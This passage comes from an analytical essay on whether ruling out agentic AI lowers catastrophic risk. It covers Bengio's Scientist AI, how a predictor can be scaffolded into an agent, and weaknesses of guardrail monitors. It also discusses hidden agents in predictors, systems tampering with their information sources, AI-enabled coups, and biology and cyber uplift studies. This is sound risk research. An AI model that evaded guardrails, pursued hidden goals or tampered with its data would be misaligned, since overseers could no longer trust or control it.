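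The argument about intelligence is that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can choose to only answer questions. With enough data to learn when acting is useful, it should match or beat the tool. Gwern also lists choices that help a system learn, such as which examples to study, how long to compute and which parts of an input to attend to.

Counting internal choices as agency makes almost every modern AI model an agent. A translation model that concentrates on the important words in a sentence makes a choice in Gwern's sense, but it doesn't work around anyone who interrupts it. The argument gives good reason to expect that the best predictors will make many internal choices, but much weaker reason to expect that they will have the kind of agency the 6 points require. A predictor could also do most of the intellectual work while a small loop around it did the acting, so the predictor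 itself wouldn't have to become more agentic to compete.

In Eric Drexler's 2019 model of AI services, advanced AI consists of many systems that each do a bounded job, such as designing a component or checking a design, and stop when they have delivered the result. Developing new services can itself be a service, so AI research could become highly automated without any single system having its own long-term goals. If customers mainly want finished work, they might get it from such services without buying a general agent.

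Drexler's model gives a reason to doubt that competition must produce agents, but it doesn't show that nobody will build them. A commenter in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying that he assumes concerns about agents are important and doesn't debate the point. The commenter thinks tools are probably key parts of AI systems that people can inspect and correct, but that the same methods would make it easy to build dangerous agents. Services could also steer toward an outcome together if one of them set tasks for the others and responded to their failures.

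### What the economic evidence supports

The economic premise has to be that, for enough valuable tasks, a system that acts is worth more than the same system advising a person, even after subtracting the cost of its mistakes. It is not enough that agents are useful. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* asserts that agents will often be commercially desirable but does not estimate the size of the advantage.

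*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates how much agency would add to economic growth by modelling two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", it can replace workers and researchers and make copies of itself. Averaged over many simulations, the economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster in Agent World and is three to four times as large by 2045 as in Tool World. The median difference is 2.6 points, which over 20 years would make the economy about 1.7 times as large, so a minority of simulations with explosive growth accounts for much of the average.

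Sytsma also built part of this result into the model. Human population growth limits Tool World but not Agent World, and Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe. Tool World also contains only specialised systems that never become generally intelligent, so the difference in growth reflects capability as well as agency. A very capable general predictor wouldn't belong in either world. A company choosing whether to build an agent weighs its own profits and costs, which may differ greatly from the effect on the whole economy. Even so, Tool World grows faster in only about 2% of the simulations. If agents could be made as safe as Sytsma assumes, giving them up would probably be expensive.

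The systems developers have built since then are more direct evidence. Yu (2026), in *Deep Research of Deep Research*, describes how uses of language models have broadened from answering questions to AI assistants and now to general-purpose agents. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports on a system that carries out the whole research process, from idea to paper. One of the system's manuscripts passed peer review at a workshop of a machine-learning conference in 2025. The institute, one of whose members co-wrote the research, calls this the first fully AI-written paper to clear formal academic review. The result shows that developers can connect models into a system that completes a long series of different tasks, though one accepted workshop paper doesn't show that the system does good research regularly. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes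 similar systems that also control automated laboratories, but calls these only "early shoots". The Hugging Face agents kept working on one problem for days.

Companies clearly want agents, and agents can already do more than book restaurants. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. But current agents are weaker evidence than they seem that a non-agentic system could be turned into an agent. The persistence and cooperation of the Hugging Face agents, for example, probably came partly from training, so their main model was not just a non-agentic predictor that someone put in a loop. According to the same website, AI systems become more "driven" as developers train them to be more effective. If so, much of their agency comes from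 training, and a forecaster who thinks such training will never work can't assume that a scaffold alone would produce equally capable agents.

### Scientist AI and the three pillars of agency

The most developed proposal for highly capable AI without agency is the "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). A Scientist AI would explain the world and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals.

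Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions available to a system, so a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has almost none. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs by estimating what they show is not goal-directed unless its designers make it favour one answer regardless of the evidence.

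Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs three pillars (intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness) to pose the dangers of an escaped agent, so removing any one should prevent most kinds of loss of control. A system without intelligence can't make effective plans, one without affordances can't carry them out, and one without goals has no reason to make any. The Scientist AI keeps its intelligence, and their conclusion calls it non-agentic because it lacks the other two pillars. They remove goal-directedness and, as a precaution, also limit affordances so that the system's only action is to report a probability.

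The design combines a world model, which proposes theories that explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Given a question X and a possible answer Y, the inference machine estimates P(Y | X) by averaging the predictions of all the plausible theories, with more weight on those that are simple and fit the data well. If two theories fit equally well and only one predicts that a drug is dangerous, the answer should reflect the possible danger.

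The claim about the pillars is plausible for a complete system but doesn't apply to a component. In the restaurant example, the predictor supplied only the intelligence, and a short program added a goal and some affordances. Bengio and colleagues recognise this. They say a language model trained only on human text has no goals, but a suitable scaffold can use it in a goal-directed way. At each step, the model writes what a person with the stated goal would probably have written. Gwern considered agents inside predictors mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 language model, proved good at imitating agents. A Scientist AI would supply the intelligence, which is much harder to build than the other two pillars.

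They also describe how someone could convert the Scientist AI itself. A user would ask it what to do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, add the new observations to the next question, and repeat. A program could do the same by estimating

P(goal achieved | hₜ, a)

for each possible action a and carrying out the action with the highest probability. The Scientist AI would still only be reporting honest probabilities. The more accurate they were, the better the resulting agent would be.

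The Scientist AI's intended use in science already has most of this loop. The system proposes theories and suggests the experiments that would best distinguish between them. People run or simulate the experiments, and the results become new data. If an automated laboratory replaced the people, the system would be much like Albert. Its goal would be to gain information, which is fairly harmless in a well-run chemistry laboratory. But Bengio and colleagues warn that even a system designing experiments might tamper with the source of its information, and they propose excluding such tampering from the experiments it can consider.

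### What the safeguards protect against

Several safeguards are meant to stop an agent from emerging inside the predictor. During training, the Scientist AI changes only its own parameters to fit a fixed set of data, so it gains nothing by changing the world. It keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long-term plan harder to maintain. Each question should also have only one correct probability. If a question asks for P(Y | X) and X is impossible, that probability is undefined, so any answer would fit and a hidden agent could choose whichever served its purposes. The design therefore has to detect and reject such questions.

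Another safeguard addresses predictions that affect what they predict, such as a forecast of a bank's collapse that may cause customers to withdraw their money. To avoid this, people could ask the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. This removes the incentive to manipulate readers, but the answer then describes a world in which nobody read the forecast. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* questions the proposal's related idea that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. It also argues that the method falls short in theory and practice, and that if it succeeded, it would lead to the same kinds of failure as agentic AI.

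Bengio and colleagues offer two reasons why a hidden agent is unlikely in the first place. A theory's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, so ten bits of secret instructions would make it 1,024 times less likely. They also expect such instructions to make its predictions worse. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes a similar argument that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it represents as true instead of what a person would say.)

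The second reason matters more than the first, because the penalty for length is fixed while evidence accumulates. With 10,000 independent observations, a theory would overcome the factor of 1,024 if it made each observation 0.07% more probable on average. Length alone therefore won't exclude agency if agency improves prediction even slightly. Gwern expects it to, while Bengio and colleagues expect hidden goals to use up computation that the system needs for accuracy. Researchers could help settle this by testing, for example, whether predictors that score better also show more signs of pursuing goals.

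LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced a mathematical safety case for this kind of predictor. Bengio, who started the nonprofit LawZero to pursue the programme, led the team behind the work. The underlying principle, according to a LawZero overview, is that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world turns out. A sound proof that a predictor has no goals would be a major advance on the problem of hidden agents, but it couldn't show that people won't put the predictor in a loop and give it a goal.

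To address that danger, Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail in which another copy of the Scientist AI estimates the chance that a question, answer or proposed action will cause harm. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system withholds the answer or blocks the action. They want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks.

The threshold would have to be very strict for a system that acts many times. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 1,000 actions that each carry an independent 0.5% chance. The guardrail allows every one of them, but the chance that at least one causes serious harm is over 99%. If the chance per action were one in a million, the total would be about 0.1%. A dangerous project might also consist of steps that look harmless separately, and a guardrail without memory would miss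 this unless another program gave it a record of earlier steps. Most importantly, anyone who controls the software can remove the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough, and also call for security, legislation and international treaties.

### What could prevent conversion

Gwern concedes that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". Whether these obstacles are strong enough to outweigh that pressure depends on who controls the models and what they would gain from an agent.

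Cost is probably the weakest obstacle. In the simplest scaffold, the model rereads the whole document every round. If each round adds 500 words, a 1,000-round task produces a document of 500,000 words, but the model reads about 250 million words in total. Programmers can reduce this by saving earlier calculations or shortening the document. The expense might deter people from turning the model into an agent for cheap, routine tasks, but it would not deter someone who expected a large profit or a military advantage.

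Legal liability, which Newport wants for the damage that AI experiments cause, could have a stronger effect. Suppose having a person check each action costs a company £2, and removing the check adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of £100,000 in damage. The added damage averages £1 per action, so the company saves money by removing the check even if it has to pay for the damage. If the possible damage is £1 million, the average rises to £10 and the check is worth keeping. But liability works worst for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than everything it owns, however many people it harms.

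A legal ban could cover harms that no company could pay for, and its success would depend partly on how many organisations had a capable model. If 50 organisations each had an independent 5% chance of breaking the ban, the chance that at least one did so would be 92%. With only three organisations, it would be 14%. Restricting access therefore helps even if it doesn't make anyone more law-abiding. A reader of Karnofsky's argument pointed out that nobody seems to have built cobalt bombs, although people know how they might work. But the reader added that such weapons need vast infrastructure and political support, whereas an agent might need only information once computers were powerful enough. Restrictions would be most effective before anyone released or stole a highly capable predictor, since the scaffold is easy to write.

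A single successful conversion would pose a different risk from widespread conversion. If a small group secretly converts a model, the resulting agent may have little computing power and many opponents, including people with equally capable non-agentic systems. If companies throughout the economy convert their models, agents may gain access to money, laboratories and infrastructure without having to seize them. A secret conversion would matter most to a forecaster who expects a single system to become powerful very quickly.

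Scaffolded predictors might also make much worse agents than models trained to act. Training on long tasks lets a model learn from its successes and failures, while an untuned predictor only continues the document as a person might have done. An early mistake becomes part of the document and may lead to others. More accurate predictors should recover more often, but they might still not match trained agents. Researchers could estimate the gap by giving both kinds of system the same long tasks, with the best scaffold available for each.

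### What conversion does to the 6 points

A forecaster can express all of this with two numbers. Let c be how much of the agent-building in the original forecast would still happen through conversion, and let d be how dangerous converted agents would be compared with the agents in that forecast. Ignoring other routes, the returned fraction is

r = c × d.

If conversion would produce 80% as many agents and they would be half as dangerous, r is 0.4. Then 2.4 of the 6 points return, and the forecaster's estimate is 6.4% instead of the 4% that a proportional fall would give. If strict controls reduced c to 10%, only 0.3 points would return. Using only the number of agents and how dangerous they are is a simplification, because a few highly capable agents might be more dangerous than many weak ones.

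The returning points still belong under escaped agents, because conversion restores the original risk to the extent that the condition of no behavioural agency fails. Conversion doesn't make misuse, accidents or structural failure more likely, so no probability has moved to another kind of catastrophe. If the forecaster instead assumes a durable limit that no scaffold can overcome, c is zero by assumption and none of the 6 points can return in this way.

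A forecaster who has only become a deflationist never removed the 6 points, so there is no reason to add any back for systems being converted into agents. Subtracting the 6 points and then adding back 2.4 for scaffolds would give 6.4%, which would be too low.

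## Could people using non-agentic systems cause the catastrophe instead?

Even if no scaffold could turn an AI system into an agent, people with long-term aims could still make plans, seek power and use a very capable system as a tool. The forecaster's estimate already includes 2 points for misuse, and that figure stays the same if misuse is just as likely without AI agents as with them. Ruling out AI agents moves risk to misuse only if it makes misuse more likely. To bring back half of the 6 points this way, misuse would have to rise from 2 points to 5.

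### People as the missing planners

Carlsmith's dangerous system combines advanced capability with planning and strategic awareness, but people could supply some of these. Suppose an intelligence agency has a system that is better than any person at hacking, persuasion and analysing foreign governments, but only answers requests. Officials could choose the objective, break it into steps, and decide when to act and hide, asking the system for help at each step. The agency could then gain the kind of power that Carlsmith fears an AI might seek.

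Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is a small example of people providing the agency behind a harmful system. The worm was sophisticated but had no aims, and its creators supplied the intelligence, the planning and the choice of target. They needed years to prepare a single act of sabotage, so the example doesn't suggest that people can do this easily or on a large scale.

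The officials and their system together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the agency has moved from the machine to the team. But a team that includes people is easier to stop than an agentic machine. Police can arrest its members, and investigators may notice their messages and spending. The members' limited time also restricts how many systems they can direct at once.

Another objection is that people who misuse AI usually want to survive and enjoy the results, so the harm would fall short of an existential catastrophe. But if a small group took permanent control of the world, everyone else would be disempowered even if nobody died. A forecaster worried about permanent disempowerment would count that as a catastrophe, but one who counts only deaths would not.

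Sceptics can also point out that powerful technologies have always been dangerous when misused. AI does differ from nuclear weapons in that copying it costs almost nothing and one system could help with many kinds of harm. It may also become capable enough for catastrophic misuse before anyone builds a dangerous agent. These are good reasons to take misuse seriously, but they apply equally to worlds that later get AI agents, because those worlds also have a period with capable tools. They therefore support keeping the 2 points but not increasing them.

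### How many systems one person can direct

Human attention limits how many systems one person can direct. If each system needs a decision every *t* minutes and each decision takes *d* minutes, the limit is *t*/*d* systems. One person could direct 30 tools that each need a one-minute decision every half hour, so a million tools would need about 33,000 people. If agents each needed a one-minute decision only once in a 40-hour week, one person could direct 2,400, and a million agents would need about 420 people.

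Every extra person could refuse to take part or expose the plan. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 34% with 420 people and almost 100% with 33,000. Independence is unrealistic, because governments keep much larger numbers of people obedient with pay, propaganda and fear. Still, the risk grows with each person added, so a conspiracy would prefer agents, which reduce the number of people it has to trust.

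Human attention is much less of a limit when the harm spreads by itself, since someone who releases a contagious disease does not have to direct each infection. It is also less of a limit when a system repeats one simple judgment, such as whether a face matches a photograph. It limits anyone trying to fight a war or run a country much more, because circumstances keep changing and opponents adapt. Ruling out agents should therefore reduce the risk of a small group seizing power more than the risk of a pandemic.

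### Seizing power without obedient agents

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard said AI was more likely to help a small group gain power over everyone else than to turn on humanity. He also warned that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to take control of the government.

Rulers currently need many other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that governments depend on soldiers, police and intelligence officers, who can overthrow a government that treats them or their communities too badly, or stand aside while others do so. The public can also protest or revolt. AI could weaken both checks by taking over much of the security forces' work and by helping the state predict unrest and stop it early. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says that coups have traditionally needed many conspirators but might need only a few if those few had very advanced AI. In its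 hypothetical example, a company executive and a handful of trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system.

The risk of someone using AI to take or keep power depends mostly on agents. To replace an army officer or a tax official, a system has to carry out orders for weeks while circumstances change and people resist, which requires behavioural agency even if the system is perfectly loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a dictator whose AI performs the key functions of the state on command. A system that only answers questions could draft the dictator's orders, but people would still have to carry them out, and they could refuse. Making agents more obedient would reduce the risk of escape but also make them more useful to a dictator.

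A would-be ruler could still use non-agentic systems to flag suspicious messages, write propaganda and find weaknesses in a constitution. These uses would probably help a ruler who already has loyal forces more than an executive who has none. Some autonomous weapons might also remain. A drone that follows a target around obstacles has some behavioural agency, but much less than the 6 points require, so a forecaster could rule out dangerous agents without ruling out drones. Coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. Ruling out agents should therefore reduce the risk of a small group seizing power, but wouldn't eliminate it.

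Inequality could also lead to catastrophe, more slowly. If AI makes most human work worthless, ordinary people could be left with nothing to bargain with. In Sytsma's Tool World, where AI only assists people, human work would keep more of its value. It is uncertain how much this bargaining power protects people. The end of slavery, for example, arguably owed more to the moral concerns of elites, backed by public opinion, than to the bargaining power of enslaved people. But public opinion has less influence on a ruler who no longer needs the public, and a ruler without AI agents would need the public more.

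A coup that would be possible only with obedient AI agents should be counted as a risk that depends on agency, even if the forecaster first counted it as misuse. If such coups account for 0.5 of the 2 percentage points assigned to misuse, ruling out agency lowers the estimate to 3.5% instead of 4%.

### War between great powers

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers war the biggest threat among the catastrophes that human decisions could cause with AI. Martin rates war as high in severity and moderate in plausibility, and a stable worldwide dictatorship as less plausible, but acknowledges that these ratings are mainly intuitive. Martin also counts unintended harm as misuse, so the ratings can't be compared directly with the forecaster's 2 points.

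Some of the ways AI could lead to war don't involve agents. Countries with nuclear weapons deter attacks partly because they could still retaliate after being hit. A system that worked out where an enemy's submarines were hiding would threaten this ability, even if it only made predictions. A government that feared losing its submarines might strike first. AI could also help engineers design weapons that favour whoever attacks first, or that are cheap enough for many countries to build.

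These dangers would be much the same with or without agents. Another of Martin's causes of war, the belief that whichever country leads in AI will permanently dominate the rest, would probably be weaker without agents. If AI could only advise people, the leader's advantage would probably be smaller and its rivals would have less reason to fight over it. The risk of war should therefore stay about the same or fall somewhat.

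### What a laboratory trial found

There is some experimental evidence on how much non-agentic AI could help people make biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reports that leading models far outperform experts with PhDs on its biology questions, but that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support such experts can give. A model that answers questions well may therefore still be of limited use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

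Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people with little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teachers or written procedures. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. People therefore did the planning and manual work, with the models giving advice.

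Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters surveyed before the trial had predicted 27% with language models and 12% without.

Since so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggest that the models helped a little. 69% of people with language models succeeded at growing cells, one of the three core tasks, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. People with models also got further on average through almost every stage of the work. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4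 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

The participants may have lacked the knowledge to recognise bad advice. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. The low success rates therefore partly reflect the weaknesses of mid-2025 models, and chat assistance may become more helpful. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate or applying them to models with extra tools and scaffolding.

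The trial by Hong and colleagues also compared people using AI advice with people using no AI. Whether ruling out agents moves the risk to people using non-agentic tools depends on how those tools compare with agents, which the trial didn't test. A third group could have worked with an agent that planned the experiments and operated automated equipment. If that group had done much better than the group using AI advice, it would suggest that ruling out agents reduces the danger from novices.

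Experts can do much more with a non-agentic system. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to propose complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. Of the 285 designs they made and tested, 16 worked. One included a change that human engineers had previously tried and failed to make work. People chose the goal and did all the laboratory work.

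This suggests that ruling out agents would protect people less from skilled attackers than from novices. There are far fewer skilled biologists than novices, and presumably very few of them want to cause a catastrophe, but they would need an agent less. The risk of a deliberate pandemic might therefore fall a little without agents, while the part that comes from experts stays about the same.

### What the cyber evaluations measure

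The evidence on cyberattacks is more dramatic but harder to apply to non-agentic systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than that trend predicted. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

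In these tests, the models carried out the tasks themselves. AISI says its simulated networks test whether a model can "sustain end-to-end planning and execution" through a long attack, which is close to a definition of behavioural agency. The scores therefore show how dangerous agents are becoming in the hands of criminals, not how well a criminal would do with a system that only gives advice. A skilled hacker might need help with just one of the 32 steps, while a beginner might be unable to carry out any, even with good instructions.

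AISI also tests separate skills on shorter tasks. One model that anyone can download performed about as well on these as a leading model from February 2026, but only as well as one from November 2025 on the long attacks. Separate skills may therefore become widely available a few months before the ability to sustain an attack. This evidence is weak because it comes from one model, and the short tasks also measure what models do autonomously.

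A better test would give the same model to two groups of people. One group would use it as an agent, while the other could ask it questions but would have to type every command themselves. If both groups included beginners and professionals, the results would show how much beginners and professionals each depend on the model's ability to act. Until someone publishes such a test, the most reasonable guess is that cyberattacks would become less common without agents, mainly because each attack would take more of a person's time.

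### Could tools suit an abuser better?

Ruling out AI agents is unlikely to increase misuse unless something else changes too. A criminal in a world with agents can usually use non-agentic tools as well, so removing agents takes away one option without adding another.

Ruling out AI agents might give abusers more dependable systems. A general who plans a coup with AI agents has to trust them. They might refuse an illegal order because their developers trained them to respect the law, or they might keep power for themselves. The general could not easily ask people to check on them either, since most people would oppose the coup. A tool with no goals of its own cannot betray anyone. If agents are much better than tools at most work, as Gwern expects, companies might stop making highly capable tools, and the general would have to use an agent or do without. If agents were ruled out, companies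 would put that effort into tools instead, and the general could use those.

This could increase misuse, but the effect may not be large. The general would still need people to do what the agents would have done, and people can refuse too. A guardrail like the one Bengio and colleagues propose might also block the general's requests, unless the general controls the software.

Misuse could also grow because defenders would lose their agents too. A company's security staff have to protect thousands of machines, while an attacker may need to find only one weak point. If agents do most of the work of finding and repairing weaknesses, losing them might hurt defenders more than attackers. AISI's results can't settle this, since the institute says they don't show how models would perform against defended company systems. In biology, attackers already have a large advantage, because a disease can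 spread faster than people can develop and distribute a vaccine. Agents might speed up vaccine development, but people would still have to run the factories and clinics.

In futures that escaped agents would otherwise have ended, people would have more time to misuse non-agentic systems. This adds little risk, since a 2% chance of catastrophic misuse in those futures would bring back only about 0.12 of the 6 percentage points that ruling out agency removes.

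These effects would bring back half of the 6 points only if they made misuse two and a half times as likely. Greater dependability seems unlikely to do that, because an abuser without agents needs many more people. The loss of defensive agents could matter more, particularly if hospitals, banks and power companies already relied on them. Researchers could measure that by having people attack and defend the same simulated network, first with both sides using agents and then with both limited to advice, and comparing how often the attackers succeed.

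## Could accidents or structural failures cause it with nobody intending it?

The forecaster also put 1 point on accidents and 1 on structural failure. Neither requires a terrorist or a would-be dictator, and the forecaster assumed that neither requires an AI agent, so both points should remain without agency. To bring back half of the 6 points, these 2 would have to grow to 5. The share for accidents looks unlikely to grow that much, and the share for structural failure might even shrink, because several well-known accounts of it depend on agents more than they seem to.

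### Errors that spread

A system with no goals can still give a wrong answer, and the damage depends on what people have connected the system to. Arnold and Toner (2021) warn in *AI Accidents* that modern machine learning is fragile and that its failures could cripple the systems that contain it, including power plants, hospitals, financial markets and weapons.

One of the most dangerous errors on record came from a system much simpler than modern AI. Early on 26 September 1983, sunlight reflected off high clouds at an unusual angle and reached the sensors of Soviet satellites watching American missile fields. The warning system classified the light as a missile launch, then reported four more. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, told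 his superiors it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, they would have had only minutes to decide whether to fire back.

Petrov doubted the warning partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing. He was able to compare the warning with other evidence, and the error stopped with him. He may not have been the last safeguard, since his superiors could also have doubted the report or waited for the radar.

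Only the people in this chain had behavioural agency. The computer sorted flashes of light into launches and other things, and it could not look for a second source when its data were misleading. Independent checks greatly reduce the risk of disaster in such a chain. Suppose a false alarm happens once a year and three independent checks each miss it one time in ten. One alarm in 1,000 then gets through, so the chance of a disaster over 50 years is about 5%. If two of the checks rely on the same faulty data and always fail together, one alarm in 100 gets through, and the chance rises to about 40%.

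Some errors also make themselves worse. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. US regulators found that a mutual fund company had been using a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of futures, contracts tied to the later level of share prices. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and buyers returned. Other researchers dispute how much of the fall these sales caused.

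A simple model shows why such a brake matters. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. If R is below 1, a single failure leads to

1 / (1 − R)

failures in total, counting itself. That is 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If R is above 1, the failures may keep multiplying until nothing is left to fail. A pause in trading lowers R by giving people time to react.

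Accidents happen without AI too, so AI adds to the harm only if it does worse than whatever it replaces, as Bales (2025) points out in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. This could happen if AI makes more mistakes than people but costs less, or makes fewer mistakes that each do more damage. Suppose 100 separate teams each run 1% of a country's power grid, and each team causes one blackout a year in its own area. If one AI system replaces them all and fails once a decade, the average customer loses power a tenth as often. But a national blackout, which used to require all 100 teams to fail at once, would happen every ten years.

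Ruling out agents would prevent some accidents, because an agent with access to a power grid can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. But it could make other accidents more likely. An agent that received a strange satellite reading might check the radar, as Petrov did, whereas a non-agentic system would just report the reading. If companies gave non-agentic systems jobs that agents would have done better, there would be more errors. But companies would also have to keep more people in those jobs, and people can catch errors. Neither effect seems large enough to change the forecaster's 1 point much, unless people became careless because they thought the systems were harmless.

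### Competition with no culprit

The term "structural risk" comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They thought analysts had covered misuse and accidents well but had missed harms that come from the situation in which people act. GovAI's summary of the paper gives nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict as examples. A system that finds hidden submarines could make war more likely even if it works perfectly and its users want peace.

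Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a technology forces people to choose between safety and performance, or makes competition seem winner-take-all. Suppose two companies sell software that manages power grids. Both would prefer that each spend another year on testing, but a company that waits alone will lose its customers, so both sell early. If a grid later fails, investigators will find a faulty program, but replacing the managers of either company would probably not have prevented the failure.

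This account assumes agency only in people and their organisations. The same kind of pressure could lead to different outcomes, such as a blackout or a nuclear war. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that structural risk overlaps with misuse and accidents, and that its boundaries are vague if the term covers only risks where structural causes are especially important. Without AI agents, the two companies would still compete in the same way, though governments might compete a little less fiercely if a lead in AI promised less power.

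Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, extends this reasoning to human extinction with several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that continues regardless of who carries out its parts, as wars and economies do. For example, if one company refuses to automate, a rival that automates takes its customers, and the economy becomes automated anyway.

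*Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a later version of the idea, in which Critch and Stuart Russell describe a "production web". Companies automate their work to speed it up, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those respond faster. People can't agree on when to slow down. Eventually the companies can supply everything they need from each other, so they no longer have a commercial reason to protect people, and they become harmful. Competition partly explains why a company whose AI served its shareholders would destroy what those shareholders need to live. If each company adds only a little to the pollution, one that stops will lose business without making the air noticeably cleaner. But the shareholders would have good reason to support a law that bound every company.

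Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains that "agent-agnostic" means that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than the particular agents who fill them. Agents still have to fill those roles. A company needs a manager who will find a new supplier when the old one goes bankrupt. If AI can't do that, people will, and an economy that people run needs them alive. In 2024, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*, Critch put an additional 50% chance on humanity dying out as a result of gradually ceding control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do). His estimate therefore concerns a world very different from one without AI agents.

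### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano's scenario, which the 2020 survey of AI researchers included, can look like a story about tools. He expects AI to help much more with easily measured goals than with others. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to make people safer. In his scenario, organisations with measurable goals will succeed more often and control a growing share of resources, and human intentions will gradually have less influence on the future.

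In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo took this scenario to be about narrow systems and doubted that they could do so much harm. To hide the true crime rate, a policing system would have to keep surveys and studies from revealing it and overcome the people who objected. Ngo thought this would take reasoning about as general as a person's. A system that could do it would be a misaligned agent, so the scenario would become the familiar one of losing control of agents.

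Christiano replied in the comments that he had not meant to draw this distinction: "I don't think I said anything about narrowness or agency." He confirmed that he had in mind systems that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve specific goals, which is close to the definition of behavioural agency. He said that if "agentic" covers everything that can steer the future, then he was talking about agents, and he agreed that "non-agentic" reasoning is not concerning. Ngo later removed the section from another version of his post.

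Ngo considered Facebook's news feed non-agentic, even though it pushed the world toward political polarisation. Christiano compared this to a toaster steering the world toward more toast, because the feed happened to have that effect and a better feed would not necessarily polarise people more. He thought a system that tested many variations on many people over long periods, and kept whatever worked, would come much closer to steering the future.

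A forecaster who has ruled out agency should therefore give Christiano's scenario very little weight. In a milder version, police forces and companies would themselves use better tools to pursue bad measures. That could do a lot of harm, but people would still choose the measures and could change them.

### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), is that a series of disruptions, none of them existential by itself, weakens society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. In the model above, each disruption would raise R. A cyberattack that causes one further failure when R is 0.5 would cause 99 when R is 0.99.

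Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into ordinary household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't coordinate a response because each has its own crisis and few people trust what they hear. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

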